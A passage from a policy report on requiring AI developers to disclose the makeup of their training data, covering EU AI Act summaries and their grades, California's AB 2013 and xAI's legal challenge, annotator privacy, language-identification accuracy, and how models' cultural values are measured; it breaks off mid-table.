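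The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one it can find. Fourteen are Google's, and another is Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models whose advice on family and work is described in section 1. The lab had listed only 20 missing summaries in August, but the increase doesn't necessarily mean compliance got worse. Developers released more models in the meantime, and the lab had announced that it would start treating some related models separately. The lab calls its list preliminary because developers can use one summary for several models if the contents are identical.

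Published summaries can be hard to find. The lab's researchers came across some of them almost by accident, and OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with each model's documentation. As with New York's hiring audits, outsiders can't easily tell whether a document they can't find was ever published.

### How good are the summaries?

Blankvoort and colleagues designed a system that grades summaries on 242 metrics in eight areas, such as general information, user data and crawled data. Crawled data has 46 metrics, while synthetic data and "other" data, which includes human-labelled data, have 28 between them.

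The lab gives each area a percentage score for six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade. In AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026), for example, the first Apertus summary as a document scores 100% for completeness but 82% for clarity, and its overall scores are 87% for transparency and 84% for usefulness. The final grades run from A+ to F.

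| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These grades, from the AI Accountability Lab's December list, are typical. The leading companies mostly receive a C or C+ for transparency and a C to a D+ for usefulness, while developers that publish their training data tend to get an A or B. Newer summaries from the leading companies have not done much better. The summary for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the lab had not yet graded the one for Claude Opus 5.5.

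Downloadable models don't always have good summaries. DeepSeek-V4 did poorly, and Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D and an F. The high grades are better explained by developers already publishing their datasets, which leaves them little to hide. Companies that keep their data private also have a reason to be vague, since Orr notes that copyright lawsuits have given developers an incentive not to reveal what they used.

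The grades measure how well a summary helps people, especially copyright holders, enforce their rights, and they don't measure bias in the data or the model. A developer that trained a model entirely on American conservative blogs and listed every blog could get a better grade than one that described a carefully balanced corpus badly. Assessors also can't confirm that a secret corpus matches its description, because they work from what the developer has published.

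This makes the lab's grades a poor substitute for the hygiene grades in section 2, where a restaurant could earn an A only by satisfying an inspector who had seen the kitchen. An AI developer can improve its grade by writing a better document, which would help researchers but wouldn't change the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, demand corrections and impose fines. It doesn't have to wait for a complaint, and the size of the possible fines gives it more influence over developers than New York City officials had over employers. But the notice rules out work-by-work checks of whether particular content was in the training data, and a regulator that reads only the summary can't verify it independently.

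Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's first formal requests, sent on August 24. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI companies in dealings with the office, had found the office's approach very cooperative until then.

The European Commission asked developers of the most advanced AI models about security and safety, and separately asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright law, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted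 them. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

These requests are likely to produce more of the missing summaries, and perhaps better lists of websites, because copyright holders want those too. They are less likely to produce information about cultures or annotators. The copyright inquiries don't concern the diversity of the data, and a developer can complete every mandatory field without giving any language's share of the data.

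The Commission plans to monitor how the form works and can revise it. It has argued that details of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires. Approximate language shares would fit in a summary much more easily, since SpeakLeash reported in one sentence that Polish and English made up about 90% of its corpus.

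## Can governments compel more detailed disclosure?

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publicly describe their training data. Although the law is much vaguer than the EU's rule, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is already asking a court to block it. The case doesn't involve cultural composition, but its arguments suggest which kinds of composition rule could survive a challenge.

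### What California requires

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, paid or free, if they were released in 2022 or later. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that includes:

1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
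4. the types of data points, or the types of labels if the data has labels
5. whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose
10. the period of collection
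11. the dates of first use
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

No item covers language, region, culture, viewpoint or annotators' backgrounds. The fourth comes closest, but a developer could answer it by explaining that the labels rank replies from best to worst, without describing the people who ranked them. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could argue that a summary needs more, but it would be hard to argue that a developer should have known to include a detail such as the share of text in Hindi.

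The June 2024 draft of California's AB 2013 would have required developers to provide sample values from their data and describe how they cleaned it, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). The final law requires them to report only whether they cleaned the data and why. This is a loss for anyone studying composition, because filtering can remove much of a region's text without changing the list of sources. The committee gave identifying and reducing bias as one reason for the bill, but neither version included a measure of bias.

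The law also sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business practices, and that California's Justice Department has requested money to do so. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) noted in January that the state's Attorney General had not explained how detailed a "high-level" summary must be.

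### What developers published

Developers chose to write brief disclosures. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together. It describes "trillions of tokens" of public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information from users or "human trainers and researchers". This last category is too broad to show where the trainers live or what they were told to prefer.

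PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first filing avoided details of particular datasets. Inflection AI, a smaller company, had to explain the purpose of its data. Its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says the data furthers a mission to build models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)", which could be said of almost any corpus.

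These filings may set the standard. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects many other developers to base their own summaries on those from OpenAI and Anthropic, after waiting to see what the large companies would do.

### The trade-secret claim

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and published a short summary of its own the next day. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, a company has to show that it is likely to win.

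xAI's first argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. To qualify, information must be valuable because rivals don't have it, and its owner must have tried to keep it secret. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims that the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them are trade secrets. For example, if a developer has found a useful collection of legal documents that its rivals overlooked, naming the collection would let them get it too.

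xAI makes the claim in two ways. The more ambitious version is that publication destroys a secret completely, so the state has taken it and owes compensation whatever its reasons. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for trade secrets. The more conventional version asks the court to weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested. xAI's best point here is that the law reaches back to 2022. The company started building models in early 2023, and legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. A rule that applied only to future models would avoid most of this problem.

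Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described the industry in general rather than its own practices. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI could still supply those details later in the case, and they would matter more against a rule that required exact figures.

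### The compelled-speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, even to state facts, as well as its power to silence them. How much the government has to prove depends on the kind of speech.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate the content of speech | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it |
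| Intermediate scrutiny (the *Central Hudson* test) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, without an undue burden |

xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between AI products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI had argued that consumers care about how a model performs and can't learn anything useful from its datasets. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could. The research in section 3 is kinder to xAI, since very few shoppers read even a license agreement, but a business choosing a model for its staff is a consumer too.

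California won, but not comfortably. Bernal thought the evidence was still too limited to decide whether the law goes further than necessary, and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires (quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026).

xAI also called the law too vague, since a company can't tell whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal was not persuaded, partly because xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. A more detailed rule would be less open to this objection. A developer told to report the percentage of its text in each of 20 named languages knows what to do, although a more precise figure is also easier to defend as a trade secret.

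xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and argues for the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also took California's side. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

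The judges heard the case on November 18, 2026, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. Developers have to comply in the meantime. A win for California would only let the state keep enforcing the law for now, because the lower court has not yet decided the constitutional claims.

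### Is a duty to report culture or bias more exposed?

The most relevant precedent is the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California had required social media companies to report on their content moderation, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because a company can't define those categories without taking a position on a political controversy.

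By that standard, a list of datasets is fairly safe, and so is a table of languages. Developers would have to make some technical choices, such as how to count a page that mixes Hindi and English, but those choices don't require a political opinion. A breakdown by culture is less safe. If a Nigerian writer living in London publishes an essay in English about marriage, a developer has to decide whether it counts as Nigerian, British or both.

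A required bias assessment is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. The developer would have to say which positions are neutral and how far its model departs from them, and these judgments are contestable even when researchers make them, as section 1 described. Sokhansanj points out that AB 2013 doesn't require reporting on bias, which makes its disclosures easier to defend as purely factual. Legislators could reduce the risk by prescribing a test, such as comparing a model's answers with responses to a named survey, so that the developer reports a result without endorsing a standard. A court might still find the choice of survey controversial.

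A disclosure rule that requires only numbers can still face strict scrutiny. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court applied that standard to a law that made professional fundraisers disclose what percentage of donations had reached the charity. That speech was not ordinary product advertising, so whether *Riley* applies to training data summaries depends largely on whether the Ninth Circuit agrees that they are commercial speech.

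In November 2026, the same court paused part of another California disclosure program. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the state can make companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but for now it can't make them report indirect emissions or the financial risks they face from climate change. This fits the idea that governments can compel direct measurements more easily than estimates and assessments. The comparison is loose, though, because climate reporting raises its own questions about what counts as commercial speech.

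A rule's purpose also matters. xAI argued that California was targeting training data to influence the views xAI's models express, and that developers might drop datasets they feared the state would consider biased. It cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

Supporters of composition disclosure hope that developers will change their data because they have to describe it, which is close to what xAI fears. Bernal rejected xAI's argument because nothing in the statute suggested that it aimed to change what models say. The phrase xAI had quoted about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" came from a labor federation that supported the bill. A legislature that required disclosure of cultural shares in order to shift models' values could not claim that its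 law had no such aim.

A disclosure requirement would be easier to defend legally if it had a narrower purpose, such as helping customers judge whether a model has seen enough text in their language. Section 2 suggested that most people could accept this aim. But it also means that American law favors the disclosures least connected to values.

### What could a competitor learn?

Developers' case for secrecy is much stronger for some facts than for others. Hattingh explains that companies can more easily claim a trade secret in specific instructions than in general descriptions, because a rival can copy the instructions. For example, a developer can reveal that it filters its data without revealing a new method for deciding which pages to keep.

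Suppose a developer reports that 1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is in Hindi. A rival learns that the developer found about 100 billion tokens of Hindi, but not which sites they came from, how the developer filtered them, how many times the model saw each page, or whether the Hindi came early or late in training. An exact data mixture would answer most of those questions and could save the rival many expensive experiments. The language share mainly shows how much effort the developer put into Hindi, which a rival can partly discover by using the model.

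Each language's share of the training data could still reveal some of a company's plans. A jump in Indonesian text, for example, might show that it was preparing to expand in Indonesia. That secret has little value once the model is on sale there, however, and rounding the figures would reduce what rivals learn. SpeakLeash, the Polish foundation, was willing to publish a combined share for Polish and English, but it is a small nonprofit, so its choice is weak evidence of how valuable such a figure would be to OpenAI or Google.

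Annotators' nationalities, ages and religions would be even less useful to a rival. Their professions might be more sensitive, since a developer that hires hundreds of tax accountants is probably working on tax. The instructions that annotators follow are a better candidate for a trade secret, because they describe in detail how the developer wants its assistant to behave. But they are also among the documents most likely to help an outsider understand a model's values.

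xAI's lawyers argue that competitors can understand information about datasets and consumers can't, but this overlooks the intermediaries discussed in section 3.

### Reporting to a regulator in confidence

Governments could collect the sensitive details without publishing them, as the EU already does to some extent. Besides the public summary, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must cover where the data came from, its main characteristics, how the provider selected and filtered it, and, where applicable, methods for detecting identifiable biases. Officials must protect any trade secrets it contains. The Act does not explicitly require even this documentation to include the share of data in each language or annotators' backgrounds, and it exempts many open-source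 models from the documentation requirement.

California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, strikes a different compromise by letting developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. This protects legitimate secrets, but in a rule requiring disclosure of training data composition, the same exemption would let developers withhold the figures readers wanted.

Confidential reporting would greatly weaken the claim that the government had taken a trade secret, since rivals would never see the information. It might also be easier to defend under the First Amendment. PPC Land explains that Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to inform the public directly, which courts distinguish from a duty to report to the government. But the rule in *X Corp.* did not survive, even though it also required companies to send their reports to the state.

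But confidential figures create no outside pressure, because customers can't compare them, journalists can't write about them, and developers can't see that a rival has ten times as much Swahili in its training data. In Tomar's study of American industrial sites, comparison with competitors seems to have been a large part of why emissions fell. With confidential reports, the regulator would have to push for change itself, and an American agency that pressed a company to alter its model's values would conflict with *Moody*.

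A better compromise would be for developers to give the regulator exact figures and access to samples of the data. The regulator would then check the figures and publish ranges. Rivals would learn little from a report that Hindi makes up 0.5 to 2% of a corpus, but an Indian ministry would learn far more from it than from any of the four EU summaries compared in section 5. The public would also get figures that somebody outside the company had verified.

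### Annotators' privacy

Information about annotators belongs to them as well as to the company. Bender and Friedman's example data statement described 16 experts by gender, ethnicity and political outlook. Anyone who knew the research team could probably have identified some of them. That may be acceptable for academics who chose to take part, but a contractor in a country that punishes homosexuality or apostasy could be in danger if a published table identified them.

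The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data on ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation as especially sensitive. A company generally can't collect it without a specific justification, such as explicit consent, and consent is questionable when workers fear losing their jobs if they refuse. Statistics that can't be traced to anyone fall outside the GDPR, but the law still covers collecting the answers behind them unless the survey is anonymous from the start.

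Even totals can reveal personal information. If a company reports 4 Muslims among 20 annotators in one quarter and 5 among 21 in the next, and only one person joined in between, colleagues can work out the newcomer's religion. Regulators can prevent this by requiring ranges, setting a minimum group size and allowing long gaps between reports. These protections work well for a workforce of thousands, but in a small team they would hide whether minorities are absent, which is what the rule was meant to reveal.

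Annotators' countries of residence and working languages are the easiest details to require, because the companies that recruit annotators usually have this information already and it is less sensitive than religion or politics. Religion and politics are more closely related to values, but companies would have to rely on voluntary answers. If many annotators declined to answer, the true shares would be as uncertain as they are for text with a large "unknown" category (see section 4).

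## How well can a corpus's makeup and a model's values be measured?

A rule on training data composition needs figures that a regulator can check, but nobody can read trillions of words. Developers use software to estimate how much of the text is in each language, which is reliable for English but poor for many small languages. A model's values are harder to measure because its answers can change with the tone of the question.

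### How software identifies a language

Developers usually sort web pages by language with a classifier, a small program that predicts a page's language from short sequences of letters and gives each prediction a confidence score. They keep the pages that score above some threshold, so the threshold affects how much of each language they count. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, an open corpus of more than 1,000 languages, and tested different thresholds by training small models on the pages each one kept. Thresholds above 0.8 worked best for Arabic and Russian, while the best threshold for Swahili was around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages labeled as Swahili. Two developers who started from the same web pages but chose different thresholds could therefore report very different amounts of Swahili without either making a mistake.

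Mislabeled pages can also inflate the count for a language that is rare in the corpus. Suppose 10,000 of a corpus's 100 million pages are in a particular language. A classifier correctly labels 9,000 of them, but it also gives that label to one in 1,000 of the other pages, which adds about 100,000 pages. Only about 8% of the pages with the label are then in the language, and the developer reports about 11 times the true number.

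In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers for up to 1,629 languages did well on standard tests. But when people checked the web text collected with these classifiers, accuracy was only about 5% for many smaller languages.

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, asked 51 volunteers to check samples from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. At least 15 collections contained no usable text. In mC4, a dataset used to train the multilingual model mT5, 93% of sentences were acceptable when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when they were weighted equally. A developer could therefore truthfully report high overall accuracy even if many of its figures for small languages were badly wrong.

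Classifiers have improved since then, but they still struggle with web text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight classifiers on more than 373,000 lines of web text in 109 languages, labeled by volunteers. The scores combine how often a classifier's labels are right with how much of each language it finds, and 100 is perfect. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 96.5 on a clean, professionally translated test set but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it supports. The two tests cover different languages, so web text may not explain the whole drop.

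For many small languages, the main text available for training a language classifier is religious. As a result, GlotLID tends to select religious text from the web, and a corpus may contain plenty of scripture in a language but miss its news and forum posts. Better software would not settle every case, because the volunteers also disagreed about some lines, usually over which of two kinds of Arabic they were written in.

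Checking a sample by hand doesn't take long. Kreutzer and colleagues report that an English speaker checked 100 well-formed English sentences in less than two minutes, and that a volunteer checking a language they didn't know might need two hours. A regulator with access to the data could do this for every language in a disclosure.

### Why language is a poor stand-in for culture

Even a perfect count of the languages in a corpus would leave most of its cultural makeup unknown, because pages from Texas, Lagos and Mumbai may all be counted as English.

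Using clues in web addresses, such as the ending ".in" for India, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) could assign a region to only 25.61% of 30.9 billion web documents. In samples, the highest-confidence labels matched the region declared in the page's code 41% of the time and the server's country 22% of the time.

These mismatches aren't all errors, because "region" can mean several things. An Egyptian recipe page might be in Arabic, have an address ending in ".com" and be hosted on a server in France. A rule would have to specify which of these determines a document's region, and developers would still have to label most documents "unknown".

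The text itself also contains clues to a corpus's makeup, such as spelling. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American spellings made up 73 to 87% of the matches in six pre-training corpora, and American forms made up 76% in 21 post-training datasets. This is good evidence that American English dominates the data at both stages. But schools and governments in India, Nigeria and Australia adopted British conventions, so spelling doesn't show whether a writer is in Lagos or London.

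These distinctions matter because places that share a language write about different things. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the topics of English pages from India and the United States, and the difference was about 37 times their threshold for random variation. How the pages differ is less clear, because when compared with labels that two people had agreed on, their software's cultural labels matched only 22% of the time, and the two people often disagreed with each other.

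The language of a text also indicates little about who published it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the same family of web corpora for news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. The English data contained 8.26 million pages from Russian state media and 2.35 million from Chinese state media. State media of all kinds supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. A developer that collected more Uyghur text might therefore be adding government publications rather than the views of Uyghurs.

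The mix of sources can also change within a single language. Among English state media pages, Li and colleagues found that the share from government-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Under an older classification of the outlets, it rose from 33% to 82%. Much of the recent increase came from independent outlets blocking web crawlers. State media were only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the change had little effect on the whole corpus, but a table of the corpus's languages would not have shown it.

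As section 4 noted, translated text can add a language to a corpus without adding its speakers' opinions. A Bible translated into Quechua, for example, is still an ancient Middle Eastern text. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 83 combinations of language and region whose documents all came from one website, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations.

Language shares still contain some information about geography. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that changing the language mix of a collection of image captions changed which countries appeared in it. It recommends reporting geographic coverage alongside language, which is sensible if the report also shows how much of the data could not be linked to a country.

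### One corpus with three English shares

Developers also have to decide what to count. A corpus might contain 80 million English pages, averaging 500 tokens each, and 20 million Hindi pages, averaging 1,000. If the developer wants more Hindi than it has, it might train on the Hindi pages four times and the English pages once.

| What the developer counts | English | Hindi | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
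| Documents | 80 million | 20 million | 80% |
| Tokens in the corpus | 40 billion | 20 billion | 67% |
| Tokens processed in training | 40 billion | 80 billion | 33% |

All three shares are accurate. A developer that wanted to seem diverse would publish the last one, and a critic would quote the first.

Documents are the worst unit for measuring a corpus's makeup because they have no standard length. In the corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, a Wikipedia document averages about 670 tokens, while a "document" in a collection of books averages 17, about the length of a sentence. Tokens are better, but their number depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers break the words of one language into many more pieces than those of another, which inflates the first language's share.

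Corpora also commonly repeat documents. Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies from their corpus, then repeated some documents based on their quality and original number of copies. The resulting models did better. Li and colleagues counted 118 million state media articles, but only 58 million would remain if they removed copies across the whole corpus.

Some developers have in the past published the percentage of their training data that is in English. Nayeem and Rafiei cite figures of about 93% for GPT-3, 89.7% for Llama 2 and nearly 90% for Claude 2. Without knowing how each company counted, we can't tell whether the gap between 93% and 90% reflects a real difference in the data.

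A rule should require developers to report each language's share of the tokens processed in training, after filtering and including repeats, because the training program adjusts the model every time it processes a text. Developers should report each training stage separately, since there is so little post-training data that it would barely change a combined total. They should also report the amount of distinct text, because using one Hindi newspaper four times raises the Hindi share without adding new opinions. To make the figures comparable, the regulator would have to specify a tokenizer, a language classifier and a confidence threshold.

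Regulators who check samples, as suggested in section 6, would also need to know how the developer drew them. In an early version of their analysis, Al Ghussin and colleagues used a sample with about one-fiftieth of the English text, and the corpus appeared to have almost nothing on Caribbean culture. The gap disappeared when they analyzed the full corpus.

### The cultural map

The most common way to measure a model's cultural values is to give it a survey written for people. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses ten questions from the World Values Survey and a related European survey. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and the qualities children should learn.

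A statistical method called principal component analysis combines the ten answers into scores on the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression scales described in section 1. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. The two scales account for 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two people at the same point on the map can still disagree about a lot.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map alongside 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" or a similar phrase, without naming a country, and measured the straight-line distance from each model to each country. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at 0.20 units, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied on the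 traditional–secular scale, with no trend over time.

The result depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The equivalent instruction for Finland increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. Across all the countries, naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. A disclosure that gave only the "distance from Jordan" could therefore show severe bias or almost none in the same model, depending on the instructions used.

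### How much of a model's position is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They wrote 30 versions of the instructions, with ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. In the combative versions, they asked for answers that were, for example, direct and decisive. They also ran one neutral version ten times to see how much a model's answers varied by chance.

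For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. σ_seed is the spread when the same model gets the same prompt repeatedly, σ_prompt is the spread across the 30 versions, and σ_culture is the spread between the twelve models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means one model's answers vary more than the models differ from each other.

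Suppose a model rates the importance of God from 1 to 10. Its answers have a spread of 0.5 across repeated runs and 1 across rewordings, while different models' average answers have a spread of 2. The ratio is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, so the question can help show how this model differs from others. If the spread across rewordings were 2.5 instead, the ratio would be 1.5, and a single answer would be a poor guide. For Mistral-7B, the actual ratio on this question was (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90 = 3.16.

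Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio for 117 model–question pairs, and it was above 1 for 49 of them (42%). The highest ratio was 5.56, for the Arabic-focused model AceGPT-7B on abortion. Larger models were not always more stable, since GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study. The change barely moved Qwen2.5-3B.

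The remaining three of the 120 pairs had no ratio because the models refused to answer. Llama3.1-8B would not rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 versions, and AceGPT-7B would not answer about national pride, so neither model could be placed on the map. Developers often train models to avoid controversial topics, and questions about them are among those that best distinguish cultures. Counting a refusal as a neutral answer would make a model look moderate when it had not answered.

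Small changes in a question's wording also affected the results. The researchers first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B sometimes refused the original question, "How important is God in your life?" Their version was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. The median fell to 0.95 when they returned to the original wording.

The Western tilt was still present despite this noise. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place leaned towards self-expression (section 1). On the traditional–secular scale, some of the ten models leaned traditional and others secular, so the tilt does not extend to everything associated with the West. Section 8 covers whether training data causes it.

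A high ratio is a reason to distrust a ranking of models, but not necessarily to doubt that they share a bias, because the ratio compares models with each other and not with people. If twelve models gave almost the same answer and people in most countries gave a different one, the spread between models would be tiny and the ratio could be high, even though the models' shared difference from people would be obvious.

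The 42% figure is also somewhat strict, because adding the two kinds of noise assumes the worst case. If they are independent, they are usually combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers Mistral-7B's ratio on God from 3.16 to 2.30. But the study could not vary the random seed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it recorded no chance variation for that model and probably made it look too stable. Most of the models were small or are now old, and every question was in English. The newest models may not have the same amount of noise, so a regulator would have to measure it before publishing those models' positions.

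### Survey answers and ordinary conversation

A stable survey answer might still be a bad measure of value bias. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to these surveys correlate with what they do, but we can't assume the same of models. Few users ask a chatbot to rate abortion from 1 to 10, but a pregnant 19-year-old might ask what to do. A model that refuses the survey question may still steer her toward or away from having an abortion.

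In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) argue that direct questions lead models to agree too readily and don't resemble normal use. They instead asked models to imagine surveying several people on a topic and write out the replies, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese. Another model labeled each reply as for or against. The researchers then compared the share in favor with real survey results.

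This let a model express a range of opinions but didn't remove the noise. Resampled sets of people's survey responses correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect consistency. The models were less consistent, especially outside English. Rystrøm and colleagues also found that models that were better at a language were not reliably closer to its speakers' values. The two did rise together in Google's Gemma models, but not in OpenAI's models outside English.

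Asking a model to imagine a survey may measure what the model has learned about public opinion rather than the values in its advice. A model could correctly predict that most people in a country oppose divorce and still encourage unhappy spouses there to divorce.

The studies of everyday requests and family dilemmas in section 1 come closer to what users experience. But they relied on AI judges, which may have their own biases and are better at detecting a large tilt than at ranking models with similar tilts.

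Survey questions are easy to repeat, and people in many countries have already answered them. Open-ended requests are closer to the harm that a disclosure rule is meant to reduce. A sensible official test would use surveys to compare the model roughly with people but judge it mainly on the advice it gives, with human raters from the relevant countries checking a sample.

### Which comparisons would be meaningful?

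If two developers counted the same way and one reported 0.1% Hindi and the other 2%, the difference would almost certainly be real. A difference between 1% and 1.1% might come from filtering or classification errors. For a language with very little text online, someone would need to check even a tenfold difference by hand. Regional and cultural shares would be much less comparable, because they would depend mainly on how each developer treated documents it couldn't assign to a region or culture.

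A mandated measure of values could show that a model, or nearly all models, differed widely from a country's population, but it could not be used to rank models. GPT-4o and Mistral-7B both scored 3.66 on the self-expression scale in neutral tests, but one of them could move 2.4 units on the map when the tone changed, so a gap of 0.3 between two models would be almost no use to a buyer.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend choosing the prompts in advance, publishing the noise next to each result, and leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 when drawing conclusions about culture. The first two would work well in a regulation, and fixed prompts would also stop developers from choosing the most flattering wording. The third would be harder to defend to the public because it would exclude abortion, the noisiest question. Publishing the full range of a model's answers, with refusals listed separately,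 would be better.

Comparing two versions of the same model on identical prompts may be most useful, because a regulator wants to know whether a developer's changes had any effect. If the new version's answers were one unit closer to those of Indian respondents, but rewording the questions could shift either version's answers by two units, the regulator could not yet say that the bias had fallen.

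## Does the makeup of pre-training data determine a model's values?

The makeup of pre-training data partly determines a model's values. Researchers have changed a model's political answers by adding text with a strong point of view to its training data, and models tend to lean the same way as the text they learned from. But the opinions in the text seem to matter more than its language, and the values of models built for India or China are not especially close to those of people there. A disclosure rule that covered only each language's share of the data would probably miss the most important part of its composition.

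### Political text in three models' training data

Ceron and colleagues compared models' opinions with those in their training data. They chose three models whose pre-training data was published and did not overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They randomly sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each corpus, leaving out code and mathematics. Two AI models then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

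| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
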